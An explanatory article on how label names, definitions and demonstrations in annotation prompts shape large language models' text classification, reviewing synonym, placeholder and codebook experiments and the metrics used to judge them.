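# How Label Names Affect Text Classification by Large Language Models

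## How a language model assigns labels, and where the label name enters

Text classification means sorting documents into categories. Researchers use it to sort news reports by type of event, social media posts by whether they attack someone, and sentences from party manifestos by policy area. They increasingly give this work to large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text one short piece at a time. The researcher describes the categories and supplies a document, and the model replies with the name of a category. This label name may be an ordinary word such as "toxic" or "riot", or a code such as LABEL_1.

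Label names that are ordinary words carry associations from training. A model has processed the word "riot" in many news stories and arguments before it processes a researcher's definition, so its answers may follow common usage where the definition differs. Researchers test for this by rewording label names, replacing them with codes, swapping them among categories, or flipping them in the prompt's examples. Proposed explanations include semantic anchoring, the hypothesis that a label name keeps its meaning from training even when the prompt gives it a different one, and priming, the hypothesis that any word in the prompt can shift later judgements by activating its associations.

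### The parts of an annotation prompt

An older kind of classifier learns its categories from thousands of texts that people have labelled by hand. Annotation by prompt, for which Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, proposes a set of standards, can start from written instructions alone. In social science those instructions usually come from a codebook, the document that lists the categories with their definitions, clarifications and examples. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reorganised three political science codebooks so that both people and models could use them. One of the three, the BFRS codebook on political violence in Pakistan, is the pattern for this invented and much shortened prompt:

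| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the news report and choose the one category that fits it best. |
| Label name | RIOT |
| Definition | Two sizeable groups fight each other, and neither is a state force. |
| Label name | VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION |
| Definition | A crowd gathers over a political matter and violence breaks out, whoever starts it. |
| Demonstration | Report: "Members of two rival student unions fought with sticks outside the library." Label: RIOT |
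| Text to classify | "Police fired tear gas at marchers who had begun to stone the governor's office." |
| Output reminder | Write the label name and nothing else. |

The correct output is VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. In the technical sense, a "demonstration" is a labelled example in the prompt, not a protest. Zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations, and few-shot prompts contain a few. Real prompts are much longer. The BFRS codebook has twelve categories and is about 1,600 words long, while the median report the model must classify has 28 words.

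The label name appears in more places than any other part of the prompt, and it is the only thing the model has to write. It appears at the start of the definition, at the end of the demonstration, and, in many prompts, in the output reminder as a sample answer.

To write the label, the model computes how probable each possible next token (piece of text) is, given everything in the prompt. Under greedy decoding, which Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used for their main comparisons in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, the software appends the most probable token and repeats the calculation. A definition can affect the label only by raising or lowering the probability of the tokens that make up a label name, because no separate step compares the document with the definition. Those tokens already have associations from training. After a story about two mobs fighting, RIOT is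 a plausible continuation even without a definition, whereas LABEL_7 becomes plausible only if something in the prompt connects it to fighting mobs.

The researcher's software then searches the output for a valid label name. Halterman and Keith print one answer in which Mistral-7B, a small model with publicly available weights, gave the label name and added an explanation, although the prompt had asked for only the label. Their program kept the label. Other answers contain no usable label. When Mishra and colleagues gave the same model only a list of label names, they could not parse 6.6 percent of its answers on sentences from party manifestos, compared with 1.0 percent on reports of US protests. Restricting the model to valid names prevents these failures, but it can also change answers that were already valid.

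### Why a correct answer does not reveal its source

Every part of the invented prompt favours the same output. The words "violent political demonstration" and the definition both suit the marchers outside the governor's office, and the prompt's one demonstration attaches RIOT to a different sort of event. A model that did not use the definitions would probably still answer correctly. Mishra and colleagues point out that in annotation research generally, label names, definitions and demonstrations normally imply the same answer, so comparing a model's answers with human labels cannot separate their effects.

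In their tests on the US protest reports, Mistral-7B reached a weighted F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken cases) of 0.665 when the prompt listed only the label names, and 0.658 when it contained the full codebook. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, scored 0.664 and 0.652. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The scores would look the same whether the definitions had no influence, repeated what the names already conveyed, or corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others.

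The codebook did improve scores on the Pakistani reports, from 0.449 to 0.548 for Mistral-7B and from 0.591 to 0.704 for the larger model. The models therefore made some use of the codebook, but the scores don't show whether they applied its definitions as rules with boundaries or picked up extra hints about each category's rough subject.

Errors can be just as hard to interpret. One manifesto sentence in the same study reads "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." (Plaid Cymru is a Welsh political party.) The human label was MARKET_REGULATION, but Mistral-7B, with 30 category entries and eight demonstrations in its prompt, wrote ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE. The most similar demonstration had that label, and the label's name echoes the opening words of the sentence. A reasonable person might also think that a definition of support for economic growth covers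 the sentence. The output doesn't show whether the demonstration, the name or the definition led to the choice. To find out, researchers have to test prompts in which these point to different labels, for instance by attaching a definition to another category's name.

### Background concepts and systematized concepts

Label names and definitions also differ in which borderline cases they cover, even when no experimenter has altered them. Halterman and Keith describe this with a distinction from Adcock and Collier's 2001 work on measurement in political science. A background concept is all the meanings that people attach to a word. A systematized concept is the version that one research team chooses and writes down, usually as an explicit definition. Several teams can start from the same background concept and arrive at different but defensible systematized concepts.

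"Protest" is a good example because its central cases are easy to label. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Defining Protest and Protest Events* treats several hundred people with "Black Lives Matter" signs blocking an interstate highway as a case that nobody doubts. Less central cases are harder, such as whether a week of daily rallies in one city is one protest or seven.

Two widely used datasets differ in which events they count as protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium is a joint project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut. Its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* cover gatherings that voice a grievance against a political target and those "expressing support" for one. Election rallies count if they are free and open to the public, and an event needs only one participant. For convenience, the guidelines use "protest" as shorthand for the whole collection, and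 they kept this shorthand after the project stopped recording labour strikes and pickets in April 2023.

CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme for coding political events in news reports, defines protest narrowly. In the codebook published by Parus Analytics, the protest category covers collective dissent, and a usage note assigns any action in support of its target to another category. But one of the protest codes is named "Demonstrate or rally". Someone who went by that name alone would wrongly code a rally of a president's supporters as protest. The mistake would carry over into analysis, because Parus Analytics lists protest at −6.5 on the numerical scale that accompanies CAMEO, well into the range for hostile acts.

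So a model that labels the president's rally a protest has made an error under CAMEO but not under the Consortium's guidelines. Neither definition is wrong, so the researcher has to judge the answer against the systematized concept in use. Halterman and Keith worry that a model may apply the background concept whichever codebook is in the prompt. Accuracy can hide this problem almost completely. If supportive rallies make up 3 percent of a collection of reports, a model that ignores CAMEO's exclusion of them loses at most 3 points of accuracy, yet anyone using the data to study opposition to a government would be counting the government's supporters as opponents.

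Törnberg advises researchers to articulate their concept before they see how the model applies it, so that the model's interpretation does not unduly influence theirs. He also recommends revising the codebook and the prompt where human coders and the model disagree, and warns that the model's persuasive explanations can sway coders. These pieces of advice are in some tension, because a disagreement may expose either a real gap in the definition or a place where the definition deliberately departs from ordinary usage. In the second case, a team that rewrites the definition until the disagreement disappears has replaced its own concept with the background concept.

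### Description and evaluation in a label name

"Protest" mainly describes an event, while "hateful" conveys both that a post expresses hostility towards people and that it is objectionable. Label names that convey a judgement in this way are called evaluative, or value-laden, labels. The description and the judgement can vary separately. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe much the same conduct but judge it in opposite ways, and "bad" conveys almost nothing except a judgement. Many label names fall between the mainly descriptive and the mainly evaluative. RIOT, for example, has a fairly definite descriptive content but is also a harsher word than "unrest".

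The descriptive information in a name can help a model find the right texts, or mislead it when the researcher's definition is unusual. The name's evaluative charge might have a different effect, making the model less or more likely to apply a condemning word to a borderline post. Only experiments can show which occurs.

A placeholder label, such as LABEL_1 or "Category A", has no meaning, so substituting it for the original name removes both the description and the condemnation. If the model's predictions then change, either loss or both may be responsible. Keeping the definition in the prompt does not fully solve this problem, because the definition may restore most of the description but also some of the condemnation, through words like "abusive" or "degrading". Testing a third name that describes without condemning, such as "negative statement about an ethnic or religious group", would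 help separate the two effects, although such a paraphrase seldom matches the original name's meaning exactly.

### Accuracy, F1 and threshold shift

The apparent size of an effect depends on the measure, and some measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, human coders read 1,000 posts and judge 100 of them hateful. A model then classifies all 1,000 twice with the same definition, but the label is named "hateful" in one run and "Category A" in the other.

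| | "hateful" | "Category A" |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged, of 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Other posts flagged, of 900 | 20 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 77.8% | 58.6% |
| Recall | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| F1, hateful category | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Estimated prevalence | 9.0% | 14.5% |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that receive the right label. Under "hateful" that is the 70 hateful posts the model flagged plus the 880 others it left alone, or 950 of 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, here 70 of 90. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, 70 of 100. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

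F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. Estimated prevalence is the share of posts that the model flags, and it is the number many social scientists wanted in the first place.

Each category has its own F1, including the category of posts that are not hateful, and there are two common ways to average them. Macro-F1 counts every category equally. Weighted F1, the main measure in Halterman and Keith's work and in Mishra and colleagues', weights each category by its number of cases, so large categories count most. In this example, a model that never flagged anything would score 90 percent on accuracy, 0.85 on weighted F1, and 0.47 on macro-F1.

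The choice between weighted F1 and macro-F1 can reverse a ranking. On the US protest reports, Mishra and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to the codebook prompt raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.658 to 0.677 but lowered its macro-F1 from 0.437 to 0.430. They had selected demonstrations similar to the report being classified, and these seldom included the rare categories. How good a score is also depends on the baseline. Halterman and Keith calculated that always answering with the most common category gives a weighted F1 of 0.51 on the protest data but only 0.16 on the Pakistani data, so a score of 0.6 is a much weaker result on the protest data.

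In the invented example, the model finds 15 more hateful posts with "Category A" but also raises 40 more false alarms, so recall rises and accuracy falls. This is the pattern of a threshold shift, a change in how readily the model assigns a category rather than in how well it tells cases apart. It is as if each post had a score for how hateful it appears, and the model assigned the label to every post above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off adds both hateful and non-hateful posts.

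Signal detection theory, a body of methods that psychologists use for human judgements of this sort, gives a way to check. It measures the separation between the two kinds of post as

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the model flags. Under "hateful" the result is 0.52 − (−2.01), or 2.53. Under "Category A" it is 1.04 − (−1.50), or 2.54. The model separates the posts equally well in both runs, and the cut-off has dropped from about 2.0 to 1.5 standard deviations above the average non-hateful post. Had it flagged 60 hateful posts and 60 others under "Category A", d′ would have fallen to about 1.75, a real loss of discrimination. The calculation assumes that the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, which a model that outputs only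 a label name gives no means of checking. Even so, it is enough to show that a drop in accuracy or F1 after a change of name need not mean that the model understands the category less well.

Whether the shift does harm depends on how the labels are used. A moderation team that sends flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer the run with more false alarms and fewer misses, but someone estimating how common hateful posts are would not. The true figure is 10 percent. The estimate from the "hateful" run is close partly by luck, because its 30 missed posts and 20 false alarms nearly cancel, while the "Category A" estimate is 4.5 points too high. A team that labeled one year's posts using "hateful" and the next year's using "Category A" would report a 61 percent rise in hateful content, even if people had posted the same things both years.

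## Rewording the labels: vaccine stance and other synonym experiments

You can test whether a label name matters by replacing it with a word of similar meaning and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this with six social media datasets in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*. One dataset contains 2,792 tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, which human coders had sorted into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-OA, a version of Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA that the OpenAssistant project had trained to follow instructions. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

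Mu and colleagues looked up alternatives in an online thesaurus and tested five sets of label names on 559 of the tweets. The prompts contained a short instruction and no definitions, so the model had little to go on except the names. The results, in percent, were:

| Label names (each set also included "Neutral") | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, LLaMA-OA | Macro-F1, GPT-3.5 | Macro-F1, LLaMA-OA |
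|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro Vaccine / Anti Vaccine (original) | 72.4 | 64.2 | 73.6 | 63.7 |
| In Favour of the Vaccine / Against the Vaccine | 73.5 | 64.4 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Positive Sentiment / Negative Sentiment | 70.8 | 58.9 | 70.8 | 52.5 |
| Belief in Vaccine / not Belief in Vaccine | 74.4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 59.5 |
| Positive Attitude to Vaccine / Negative Attitude | 72.3 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 61.3 |

For GPT-3.5, the best and worst sets of names are only 3.6 points of accuracy apart, or about 20 tweets. Accuracy measured on 559 tweets has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so another sample could easily produce a different ranking. LLaMA-OA's scores vary more. With the sentiment names, it lost 5.3 points of accuracy and 11.2 points of macro-F1 compared with the original names. The three categories are similar in size, so the larger fall in macro-F1 suggests that the model did especially badly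 on one of them.

### Sentiment is a different question from stance

The weak result might be due to the good and bad connotations of "positive" and "negative", but it might also be due to the difference between sentiment and stance. For example, the invented tweet "Furious that my clinic has run out of vaccine again" has negative sentiment but a favourable stance on vaccination, so a model that labels it by sentiment gets the stance wrong.

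The attitude names help separate these explanations because they keep "positive" and "negative" but specify an attitude to the vaccine. With these names, LLaMA-OA regained 4.8 of the 5.3 points of accuracy and 8.8 of the 11.2 points of macro-F1 it had lost. Most of the loss should have remained if the two adjectives had caused it, so the change of question is the more likely cause, although this is one comparison on one dataset. "Negative sentiment" is also a poor test of evaluative charge, since it describes a tweet's tone without condemning anyone.

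"Anti Vaccine" is closer to a condemning label, because "anti-vaxxer" is often used as a reproach. Replacing the original pair with "In Favour of the Vaccine" and "Against the Vaccine" raised accuracy by 1.1 points (about six tweets) for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points (about one tweet) for LLaMA-OA. So there is no sign that the negative connotation mattered, but it could still have shifted the models' threshold for applying the label with little net effect on accuracy.

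Individual answers changed more than the totals. GPT-3.5 made 145 errors on the vaccine tweets in an average run, but only 82 tweets received the same wrong label under every wording. The other errors, about 63 per run, were on tweets that received a different label under at least one other set of names. Mu and colleagues inspected the errors that persisted across wordings in all six datasets and traced some to incorrect or debatable human labels. A majority vote over the five vaccine sets gave GPT-3.5 an accuracy of 74.7 percent, barely above its best single set. For LLaMA-OA, the vote was no more accurate than the original names.

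Vaccine stance turned out to be the least sensitive of the six tasks. For each task, the lowest and highest accuracy and the names that produced them were:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-OA |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine stance | 70.8 (Positive Sentiment) to 74.4 (Belief in Vaccine) | 58.9 (Positive Sentiment) to 64.4 (In Favour) |
| Complaints | 80.4 (Criticism) to 87.8 (Complaint) | 55.2 (Discontent) to 82.3 (Grievance) |
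| Bragging | 75.2 (Excessively Proud) to 84.3 (Bragging) | 77.9 (Excessively Proud) to 88.4 (Showing off) |
| Stance on rumours | 39.7 (Support / Dismiss) to 51.5 (Support / Deny) | 46.1 (Support / Deny) to 55.4 (Support / Dismiss) |
| Sarcasm | 62.9 (Sarcasm) to 77.8 (Disingenuous) | 56.8 (Disingenuous) to 75.2 (Satire) |
| Hate speech | 64.1 (Toxic) to 73.9 (Hateful) | 58.1 (Derogatory) to 75.6 (Hateful) |

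The best label name often differs between the two models. "Disingenuous" gave GPT-3.5 its highest accuracy on sarcasm and LLaMA-OA its lowest. Many of the replacements also differ in meaning from the originals. A person can be discontented without complaining, and satire is a genre that need not be sarcastic.

Some of the apparent improvements are doubtful too. Changing the label from "Bragging" to "Showing off" raised LLaMA-OA's accuracy from 82.8 to 88.4 percent but lowered its macro-F1 from 62.6 to 56.3. About 88 percent of the tweets in that dataset contain no bragging, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate. The new name seems mostly to have made the model flag fewer tweets.

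### Hundreds of label sets

Mu and colleagues compared at most five sets of names per task. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested 31 to 248 sets on each of nine English stance datasets. They used the results to develop LOADS, a method for choosing label names automatically.

The researchers began with the label names already used in the nine datasets, such as "for / against" and "agree / refute". They then collected synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and from the AI model Claude, and removed unsuitable suggestions by hand. They put each set of labels into the same prompt, which listed the options without defining them. The main tests used three small open models: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Flan-T5-xl, with 3 billion.

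Changing only the label names changed the F-score by more than 0.1 between the best and worst sets, for every model and dataset. On Emergent, a dataset of news headlines and the claims they discuss, Llama 3 scored 0.740 with its best set, 0.467 with the original "for, against, observing" and 0.387 with "pro, con, neutral", where it chose "con" far too often. On another dataset, Flan-T5-xl nearly always answered "support" when the options were "support, deny, neither". These failures look like extreme threshold shifts, in which the model gives one label to texts from every category.

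The gap between best and worst exaggerates the effect of an ordinary choice of words, though. On Perspectrum, a dataset of debate arguments, most sets of label names worked fine and a few did very badly. Llama 3.1's scores ranged from 0.376 to 0.909, but the average over all sets was 0.832, and the original names scored 0.809.

Li and colleagues also varied the order of the label names in the prompt. On average, this changed Flan-T5-xl's scores by 0.015 to 0.036, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1's by 0.044 to 0.158. The best label sets sometimes lost more than 0.2 in a new order and never gained as much as 0.1, while some poor sets improved a lot. They take this as evidence that sensitivity to order depends on the words. Part of the pattern would appear even if it didn't, because they had picked the best and worst sets by their scores in the original order. A set that did well partly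 because that order suited it is likely to do worse in another.

Elaboration, their term for expanding "agree" into "agree with the claim" or something longer, mattered less. Most average changes were below 0.06, but a few individual scores rose or fell by 0.2 or more.

In a smaller appendix test that bears more directly on codebooks, Li and colleagues added a one-sentence explanation of each label to the prompt and looked at the label sets that had scored worst without it. Llama 3's score on Emergent with "pro, con, neutral" rose from 0.388 to 0.560, still well short of the 0.740 that the best names reached with no explanation. Flan-T5-xl's score with its worst set on the same dataset, "support, deny, neutral", fell from 0.487 to 0.378. A full codebook might do better than one-sentence explanations, but they did not test one.

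### Choosing names by kurtosis

LOADS selects names using a measurement from inside the model, so it needs no human-labelled texts. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Li and colleagues recorded these outputs in the last layer when the model produced the first token of its label. Sets of names that produced fewer outliers, meaning neurons with extreme outputs, tended to score better.

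Their measure of outliers is kurtosis, a standard statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

Kurtosis = E[(N − μ)⁴] / (E[(N − μ)²])²

Here N is the output of a neuron, μ is the mean output, and E is the average over all the neurons. The fourth power gives much more weight to values far from the mean, and the denominator removes the effect of the overall spread. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

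Kurtosis is highest when extreme values are rare, although Li and colleagues describe it as measuring the number of outliers. If 99 of 100 neurons output 0 and one outputs 10, the kurtosis is 98. If 90 output 0 and ten output 10, it drops to about 8.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Compile a list of candidate label sets, with the names in each set in the same order.
2. Run the model with each set on about 100 unlabelled texts and average the kurtosis.
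3. Choose the set with the lowest average.

Higher kurtosis tends to go with worse performance, but the link is inconsistent. Across three models and eleven datasets, two of them about topics rather than stance, 28 of the 33 rank correlations were negative. The strongest was −0.60, several were close to zero, and one was +0.24. These correlations also don't establish whether the outliers cause errors or merely accompany an unsuitable label name.

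For the final test Li and colleagues added two more models and compared the selected names with each dataset's original ones. Averaging their published scores over the eleven datasets gives:

| Model | Datasets on which LOADS scored higher, of 11 | Average change in F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11 | +0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10 | +0.068 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 6 | +0.006 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 7 | +0.003 |
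| Flan-T5-xxl (13B) | 7 | +0.001 |

Nearly all of the average benefit went to the two Llama models. The largest single gain was Llama 3's on Emergent, from 0.342 to 0.587, and the largest loss was Flan-T5-xxl's on a dataset of online debates, from 0.760 to 0.616. Flan-T5-xxl also lost 0.14 on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The Flan-T5 models had trained on that dataset, which Li and colleagues suggest is why the original names worked so well. The best names also depended more on the model than on the dataset. LOADS chose "endorse" and "deny" for Llama 3 on every stance dataset but often chose other words for other models, so a researcher can't rely on a general list of good label names.

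### People and models with the same instructions

If replacing a label name with a synonym changes a model's answers, the model may be reacting to something superficial, or the new word may mean something different. One way to find out is to test people on the same change. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten versions of the instructions, and nobody worked with more than one version of a task. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered 100 times per text and version. The researchers then compared the answers to each version with the answers to the base version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

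One version of the emotion task replaced all thirteen label names, for example "anger" with "fury", "sadness" with "grief" and "trust" with "confidence". People's answers diverged from the base version by 0.44, and the models' by 0.35 to 0.48.

These figures are similar, but the human one includes much more noise because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution. Changing "or" to "and" before the last label should make no difference, yet human answers diverged by 0.32, compared with at most 0.04 for the models. The new names therefore affected people less than 0.44 suggests, though the effect was still statistically significant.

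People and models differed more clearly when the instructions listed the offensiveness scale in reverse. The models' answers diverged by 0.18 to 0.48. People's answers diverged by 0.32, almost the same as for "and" in that task (0.31), although a significance test detected a difference.

People may reasonably answer differently when "fury" replaces "anger". A complaint about a late train may express anger but not fury, and "monotony", which replaced "boredom", describes a situation more readily than a feeling. These prompts didn't define the labels, so a model that kept the same answers would have missed a real difference in meaning. If a codebook defined each category identically under both names, changing the answer would be a fault. Li, Papay and Klinger added definitions in separate versions of the prompt, but only with the original names.

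### Full codebooks and newer models

The wording of the instruction also affects the results. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), using synonyms in the instruction changed the annotations by 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Restructuring the instruction's clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other phrasings.

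Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, argue that such instability comes mostly from small models and from prompts that contain too little information. Their study, published in PLOS One in August, used three detailed codebooks from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in players' messages in a public goods game. The other two rate how many steps ahead players think in a voting game and in a set of coordination games. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, along with two open models from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

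The design was factorial, meaning that the researchers combined every level of one component with every level of the others. The category definitions appeared either in full or as a single sentence. The description of the experiment appeared in full, at two shorter lengths or not at all, and so did the theory behind the strategic categories. This gave 8 prompts for the promise task and 32 for each strategic task. In further runs they added the codebook's worked examples, or changed the formatting, framing and wording of the shortest and fullest prompts. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on this percentage of messages:

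| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line category descriptions | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Full codebook text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text and worked examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 82 to 88 percent agreement comes from the bottom row. That range is GPT-5.4's, although the paper presents it as the result for all four models. Qwen 3.5 397B scored 78 to 87 percent, and the two small models scored 68 to 83 percent. The researchers scored only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which removes many of the hardest cases.

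When the prompt included the full codebook text, its format and exact wording hardly mattered. Only 2 of 48 comparisons between formats were significant at the strict threshold of p < 0.001. Paraphrasing the codebooks by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English changed accuracy by less than one point for every model when the prompt had no worked examples. But adding a sentence that named the type of game raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 3 points on two of the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, was less stable with one-line prompts. Six of twelve format changes affected it significantly, four for the better and two for the worse.

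Li, Zhao and Scarton's stance experiments used small models, and most of the prompts contained no definitions. Çelebi and Penczynski associate both features with instability. But Çelebi and Penczynski kept the output codes fixed and reworded only the text around them, whereas Li, Zhao and Scarton reworded the labels themselves. Çelebi and Penczynski also call their material a best case, because the players' messages have a narrow vocabulary and the codebooks are unusually thorough.

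They suggest that stable answers under rewording are a sign that a prompt contains enough information. But a model that relied on a familiar category name and ignored the definitions would also give stable answers when the definitions were paraphrased. The strategic tasks rule this out for GPT-5.4, whose accuracy fell from about 81 percent to below 50 when the prompt contained only one-line descriptions. The promise task does not rule it out, because the full text raised accuracy by only one point. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute this to the model already knowing what a promise is. Yet the worked examples then added 14 points, so the coders may have been using a notion of a promise that differed from the everyday one and that the definitions failed to convey. Measuring how much the word "promise" influenced the model's answers would require replacing it, for instance with a placeholder.

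## Replacing label names with placeholders in political codebooks

Halterman and Keith tested the effect of label names using the BFRS codebook on political violence in Pakistan. In their placeholder test, they replaced names such as RIOT and TERRORISM with codes such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions. In their reassignment test, they kept the names but moved them to other categories' definitions. Two small models matched the human labels less well after either change. The models therefore depended on something in the original arrangement, but the lower scores do not show what it was.

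### Twelve kinds of violence

The BFRS events come from *Dawn*, an English-language newspaper in Pakistan. Halterman and Keith could not obtain the original articles, so they classified the short summaries the project's annotators had written. Most summaries describe only the event that determined the human label, which makes the task easier than classifying a full article. The table covers the 4,495 summaries in the development set and shows Mistral-7B's precision and recall with the full codebook and the original label names.

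| Label name | What the category covers | Summaries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSASSINATION | A non-state attacker tries to kill a particular person | 1,433 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| TERRORISM | Non-state groups use planned political violence against noncombatants | 872 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | A crowd gathers over a political event and violence breaks out | 567 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
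| RIOT | Groups clash or a crowd turns violent, with no state force involved | 443 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| OTHER | Unclear or unclassifiable incidents | 291 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| GUERILLA_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES | Bombings, kidnappings and similar attacks on soldiers or police | 199 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| ATTACK_ON_STATE | Another country's armed forces attack Pakistan | 192 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| GOV_ATTACK_ON_NONSTATE_COMBATANTS | State forces attack militants | 181 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
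| CONVENTIONAL_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES | Ambushes, gun battles and similar attacks on soldiers or police | 152 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| GOV_ATTACK_ON_CIVILIANS | State forces attack civilians, except at protests | 90 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| DRONE_ASSASSINATION | An assassination attempt by drone | 43 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| THREAT_OF_VIOLENCE | Someone threatens violence for political purposes | 30 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Some of these names have a broader ordinary meaning than their definitions. Many people would call a militant raid on an army post an attack on the state, but in BFRS only another country's armed forces can commit an ATTACK_ON_STATE. One summary describes heavy gunfire against an army picket two days after a Taliban deadline expired. The human label was a guerrilla attack on government forces. Mistral-7B answered ATTACK_ON_STATE, even though its explanation correctly described the Taliban as non-state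 attackers, which rules out that label. The precision and recall in the table imply that the model wrongly applied ATTACK_ON_STATE about 120 times.

Misleading names cannot explain all the errors, though. GOV_ATTACK_ON_NONSTATE_COMBATANTS describes its category almost completely, yet Mistral-7B found only about 1 percent of the cases.

The table also shows a pattern that might come from the harshness of some names. Mistral-7B used ASSASSINATION, TERRORISM and RIOT much less often than the human coders did. For example, it applied TERRORISM to about 400 summaries, while the coders applied it to 872. A tendency to avoid harsh labels would produce this pattern, but so could haphazard errors, which tend to move cases from common categories to rare ones. These are three of the four most common categories. Placeholder results for each category could show whether the model used LABEL_9 more often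 than TERRORISM. Halterman and Keith report only one average score per model, which can't isolate the effect of harshness because the placeholders also replaced descriptive names like DRONE_ASSASSINATION.

### Seven tests of whether a model can use a codebook

The placeholder and reassignment tests are the last two of seven that Halterman and Keith propose. A team can run the first four before it has any human labels.

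| Test | What the researchers do | Result on BFRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Check that the output contains a valid label | Three of four models did well |
| 2. Definition recovery | Give the model a definition copied from the codebook and ask for its label | Three of four did well |
| 3. Codebook examples | Do the same with the codebook's own examples | Three of four did well |
| 4. Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | All four models changed some answers |
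| 5. Exclusion criteria | Add an arbitrary exception to a category | Both models tested did poorly |
| 6. Placeholder | Replace the label names with codes | Both did worse than with the original names |
| 7. Reassignment | Move the label names to other definitions | Both did worse than with the original names |

The four models were Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, all small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Halterman and Keith dropped OLMo-7B because it failed the early tests. They also dropped Mistral-NeMo-12B, because its slightly better results did not justify the computation it required, and ran the last three tests on the remaining two models.

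Definition recovery seems to show that the models could connect a definition with its label, but several BFRS definitions contain the category's name. The one for RIOT begins "A riot is a violent clash", so a model could pass the test by copying a word. The test would be stricter with placeholder labels and with the category's name removed from the definition.

The exclusion test is a better measure of whether a model applies a rule. It adds a rule to a category's codebook entry, such as one stating that the category does not apply if the document discusses elephants, and inserts a sentence about elephants into the document. Each model is tested on all four combinations of changed and unchanged codebook and document. It passes only if it drops the label when both the rule and the elephant sentence are present and keeps it in the other three cases. Neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B did this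 reliably, even with the ordinary label names, so their trouble with written rules is not limited to prompts with strange labels.

With the original label names, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.53 and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.57. A chart in the article shows that both models scored lower on the placeholder and reassignment tests, but the text doesn't give the figures. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models rely on the meaning of the label names.

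### Other reasons for a lower placeholder score

In the full BFRS prompt that Halterman and Keith print, category names appear in the labels, the output reminder, plain-word headings such as "Category: riot", and cross-references. For example, the notes on RIOT refer the coder to "Violent Political Demonstration" when police are involved. The article does not specify whether the placeholder test removed the names from the headings or cross-references.

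Leftover names could distort the result in either direction. If "Category: riot" stays above LABEL_8, the model can still use the old name, so the test underestimates how much the name matters. If a note still directs the model to VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION, a model that follows the note will produce a label that no longer exists. The scoring counts this as an error, so the test overestimates how much the name matters.

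The score may also fall because the definitions are incomplete. For example, the one-sentence BFRS definition of *assassination* covers an attempt by a non-state entity to kill a specific individual, which arguably includes a man who kills his brother in a family quarrel. But the codebook gives a very similar case as an example of OTHER. The word "assassination" suggests a political killing, which helps the model exclude family murders, and replacing it with LABEL_1 removes that hint. In this case the model would be right to use the ordinary meaning of the name to fill the gap in the definition.

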